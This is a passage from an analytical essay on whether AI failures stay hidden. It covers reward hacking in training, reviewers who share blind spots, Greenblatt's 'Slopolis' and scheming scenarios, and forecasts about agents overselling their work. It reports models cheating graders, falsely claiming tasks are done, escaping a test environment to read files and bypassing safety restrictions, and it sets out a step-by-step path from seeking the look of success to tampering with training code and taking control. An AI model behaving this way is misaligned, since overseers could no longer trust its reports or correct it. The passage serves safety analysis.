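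But Anthropic did find the faulty environments. It then examined every environment of that type and removed the bad ones until it could improve them. Mythos 5.1 tried to cheat in roughly a fifth of its training, but it earned a reward by cheating only 0.06% of the time. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* infers that Anthropic's graders had improved faster than the model. So checking can catch up with a model's cheating, at least where someone can write a good grader.

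People already commonly rely on AI reports. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1, one instance of Mythos 5 talked to the model and another judged the conversation. Adding people doesn't always help. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers who approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, which they spent mostly on confirming one demographic characteristic. They neither examined nor understood how the system had classified the target. But developers still have other evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also draws on real use inside the company and on outside testers, one of whom saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it.

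Shared errors are dangerous because they make extra reviewers nearly useless. Suppose that a share $c$ of failures fools every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses a share $q$ of the rest. The share that gets past all $n$ reviewers is

$$c + (1 - c)\,q^n.$$

If each reviewer independently misses 30% of failures, ten reviewers together miss about six in a million. But if all the reviewers miss the same 20% of failures, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest, one reviewer still misses 30% while ten together miss about 20%. Comparing their verdicts wouldn't reveal those shared misses, because all ten reviewers would agree.

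AI reviewers probably share some errors. Mythos 5.1 grades Claude models more generously than Mythos 5 did, and misleading write-ups fooled several of Greenblatt's reviewers. But those reviewers did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for, so at least some of their blind spots could be corrected. Even one outside check can help a lot. In the example above, a person who catches half the failures that every AI reviewer misses would cut the missed share from 20% to 10%. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity's resilience has rested on having many parts that fail in different ways, which is a reason to worry if everyone relies on a few similar models.

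The payments company Klarna was able to reduce its reliance on AI. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and resolving queries in under two minutes instead of eleven. The company shrank its workforce, but the assistant, though fast at routine questions, proved much worse at unusual ones. Klarna admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Chin and colleagues warn that such reversals get harder when an organisation has spent heavily on a system or fully automated a process. They recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, with a fallback for the work it takes over.

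Each of the four conditions holds to some extent today, but there is no evidence that all four hold strongly in any one setting. That could happen in AI safety research, where the work is hard to check and companies may soon hand most of it to AI.

### Slopolis

Greenblatt calls the future he thinks we are heading for "Slopolis". In it, even very capable AIs do poor work that looks good, in areas where checking is difficult or experts disagree. The AIs may not know that the work is poor. He compares it with four other futures:

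- *Hackistan*, where AIs often cheat blatantly, and people can usually detect the cheating afterwards but struggle to eliminate it;
- *Schemeria*, where AIs clearly have long-term goals of their own, perhaps because people have repeatedly caught them acting on those goals;
- *Lurkville*, where AIs are scheming but nobody has caught them;
- *Easyland*, where training generalises well and AIs don't scheme.

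These are caricatures, and he expects a mixture. At the start of 2025 he thought Hackistan might be coming, but he now thinks Slopolis is more likely around the time AI research becomes fully automated. He would worry much more about the two scheming futures if models began to reason or store memories in a form that people can't read.

Greenblatt thinks people will have a reasonable chance of noticing Slopolis, so it isn't a hidden failure in the strictest sense. He is less sure that they will be able to fix it, and he thinks AI companies are biased against seeing it. The danger comes from the plan to hand safety research over to AI, probably in a hurry, with each generation of systems helping to make the next one safe. Judgments about the quality of that research are also hard to check. If the first generation does the research badly, the next may inherit the fault.

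A system that never resists could therefore let through a successor that does. The successor's resistance would make correction impossible, but the cause would be an earlier proxy failure that people hadn't corrected in time. The argument that proxy failure alone can't lead to an uncorrectable catastrophe does not rule this out, because it covers only one system at a time.

Greenblatt's essay also describes a more direct path from apparent-success-seeking to takeover, in a section that Alex Mallen mostly wrote:

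1. Companies train models on real, long-running work, partly to stop them overselling and cutting corners.
2. The reward then depends on what happens over longer periods, such as whether anyone ever notices a cheat.
3. Models learn to pursue apparent success more broadly and over a longer time, which may include tampering with records or with the code that trains them.
4. For a capable enough model, taking control becomes the most reliable way to keep looking successful.

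This is close to Christiano's second story and also ends in resistance, so it counts against premise 4, that proxy failure alone doesn't produce a resisting system. The third step is the least certain, since even Hacker-Opus showed no sign of planning that far ahead.

### The forecasts so far

For the year from April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. Both figures are for tasks that are about as hard to check as his were, and that stretch the new models as far as his stretched Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was fairly confident that agents would stop quitting early, but unsure whether they would stop overselling their work. But he thought it very likely that similar misalignment would persist on tasks that are *very*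 hard to check.

Eight months later, the visible faults seem to have shrunk. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic employee who created the coding tool Claude Code, said in June that Fable 5 was the first model he had used that was so methodical, checking that a fix had worked before declaring success. His remark appears in thezvi's review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the end of June, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was markedly less prone than Sonnet 4.6 to sycophancy and to inventing facts. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

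Other evidence is less encouraging. The *Mythos 5 Failure Log* lists six kinds of failure that recurred in Anthropic's own daily use of that model, including bypassing safety restrictions without considering why they existed. Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

In November, Anthropic reported on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to plan scientific research. The report, as quoted by thezvi, found that the model, like earlier ones, showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

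So the faults that are easy to see are fading, while poor judgment persists on work that takes an expert to assess. This is roughly what Greenblatt predicted. Nobody can score his forecasts yet, because none of these reports covers the changing set of tasks they specify, but the 70% forecast looks likely to come true and the 45% one remains uncertain.

### Errors that nobody is hiding

One commenter on Greenblatt's essay argues that another problem could remain even if overselling disappeared. People can notice when an AI doesn't really try, because it also cuts corners on easy tasks, where they can see it. But an AI that tries hard and isn't good enough may produce solutions to difficult problems that look right both to people and to the AI. The commenter suspects that this second problem is more dangerous because it is harder to see.

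Mythos 5.2's inflated ratings of novelty might be errors of this kind. If the model sincerely rates a small change as a breakthrough, asking "are you sure this is new?" may get the same wrong answer. Training it to confess wouldn't help either, because a sincere mistake involves no deception to confess.

Still, honest mistakes have no particular tendency to look right, so an AI that is bad at a subject should produce plenty of work that looks wrong. Experts noticed the failures in Anthropic's exercise. Honest errors become much harder to catch if training or reviewers have filtered out the ones that look wrong. They are probably the greater danger in conceptual safety research, where there may be no experiment to settle the question. In ordinary programming, someone can run the code, and faulty code will fail even if the agent was sincere.

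### Objections from history, customers and visible failures

One critic of Christiano's Part I points out that people have had powerful optimizers for decades. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever was in the computer's solution. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

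The critic thinks people usually try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it gives silly answers, and keep it for the problems it suits. Computers made it far easier to pursue whatever people could express in numbers, yet people did not stop caring about love or justice. If AI were going to be different, some of the damage should already have been visible at the end of the 2010s, when the critic was writing. The critic also asks why this weakness deserves more worry than machine learning's many others, such as its need for large amounts of data.

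The main reply is that Dantzig could read the diet his program proposed before he ate it, whereas an AI agent acts on its own answer, often before anyone has looked. The 500 gallons of vinegar were also an obvious mistake. Training on approval tends to remove answers that look wrong, so the errors that remain are harder to spot. Christiano's story is also about a world in which AI runs most of the economy, which has no precedent. More capable models will probably not have many of the other weaknesses, but greater capability doesn't make it any easier to measure whether advice was good. The complaint about missing evidence is also weaker now, given GPT-4o's flattery and the false reports from coding agents. Dantzig's case does show that people quickly drop a bad proxy when they have to live with the results themselves.

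Another objection is that AI companies have strong reasons to fix the problem even if they care nothing about safety. Customers won't keep paying for an agent that reports unfinished work as done, and an agent that overstates its results also hinders the companies' efforts to automate their own research. The improvements since April suggest that companies are fixing the problem.

Greenblatt accepts much of this. He expects the faults that are easy to notice and measure to improve reasonably quickly without special effort. But he thinks companies might fix them by collecting better training data for the tasks they care about most, or by concentrating on research that has clear scores, and neither would do much for safety work that is hard to check. New methods of supervision might help with tasks where people mostly agree on the answer. Only methods that make good behaviour generalise widely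 would mostly solve the problem, and then only if the AIs weren't scheming. Customers also rarely need an AI to do deeply confusing conceptual research by itself. He concludes that commercial pressure might help a lot but won't be enough.

People also keep noticing failures, including some that passed every official check. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. An AI tool had allegedly helped write the slogan. Chin and colleagues recount that seven people took part in the four-stage approval process and none of them mentioned the massacre. Some had signed off without opening the attachments. The public noticed, and the company's chief executive lost his job. One discovery can also expose many more failures. After Anthropic found some bad training environments, it examined all the others like them.

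This is the best reason to doubt that failures would stay hidden for good, but it depends on what people do after they notice them. In Christiano's second story, people notice the Ponzi scheme, the false earnings and the captured city. They penalise each fraud and add more sensors, and the machines learn to avoid being found out. By contrast, Anthropic took the faulty environments out of training, which removed the reward for cheating as well as the cheating it had seen.
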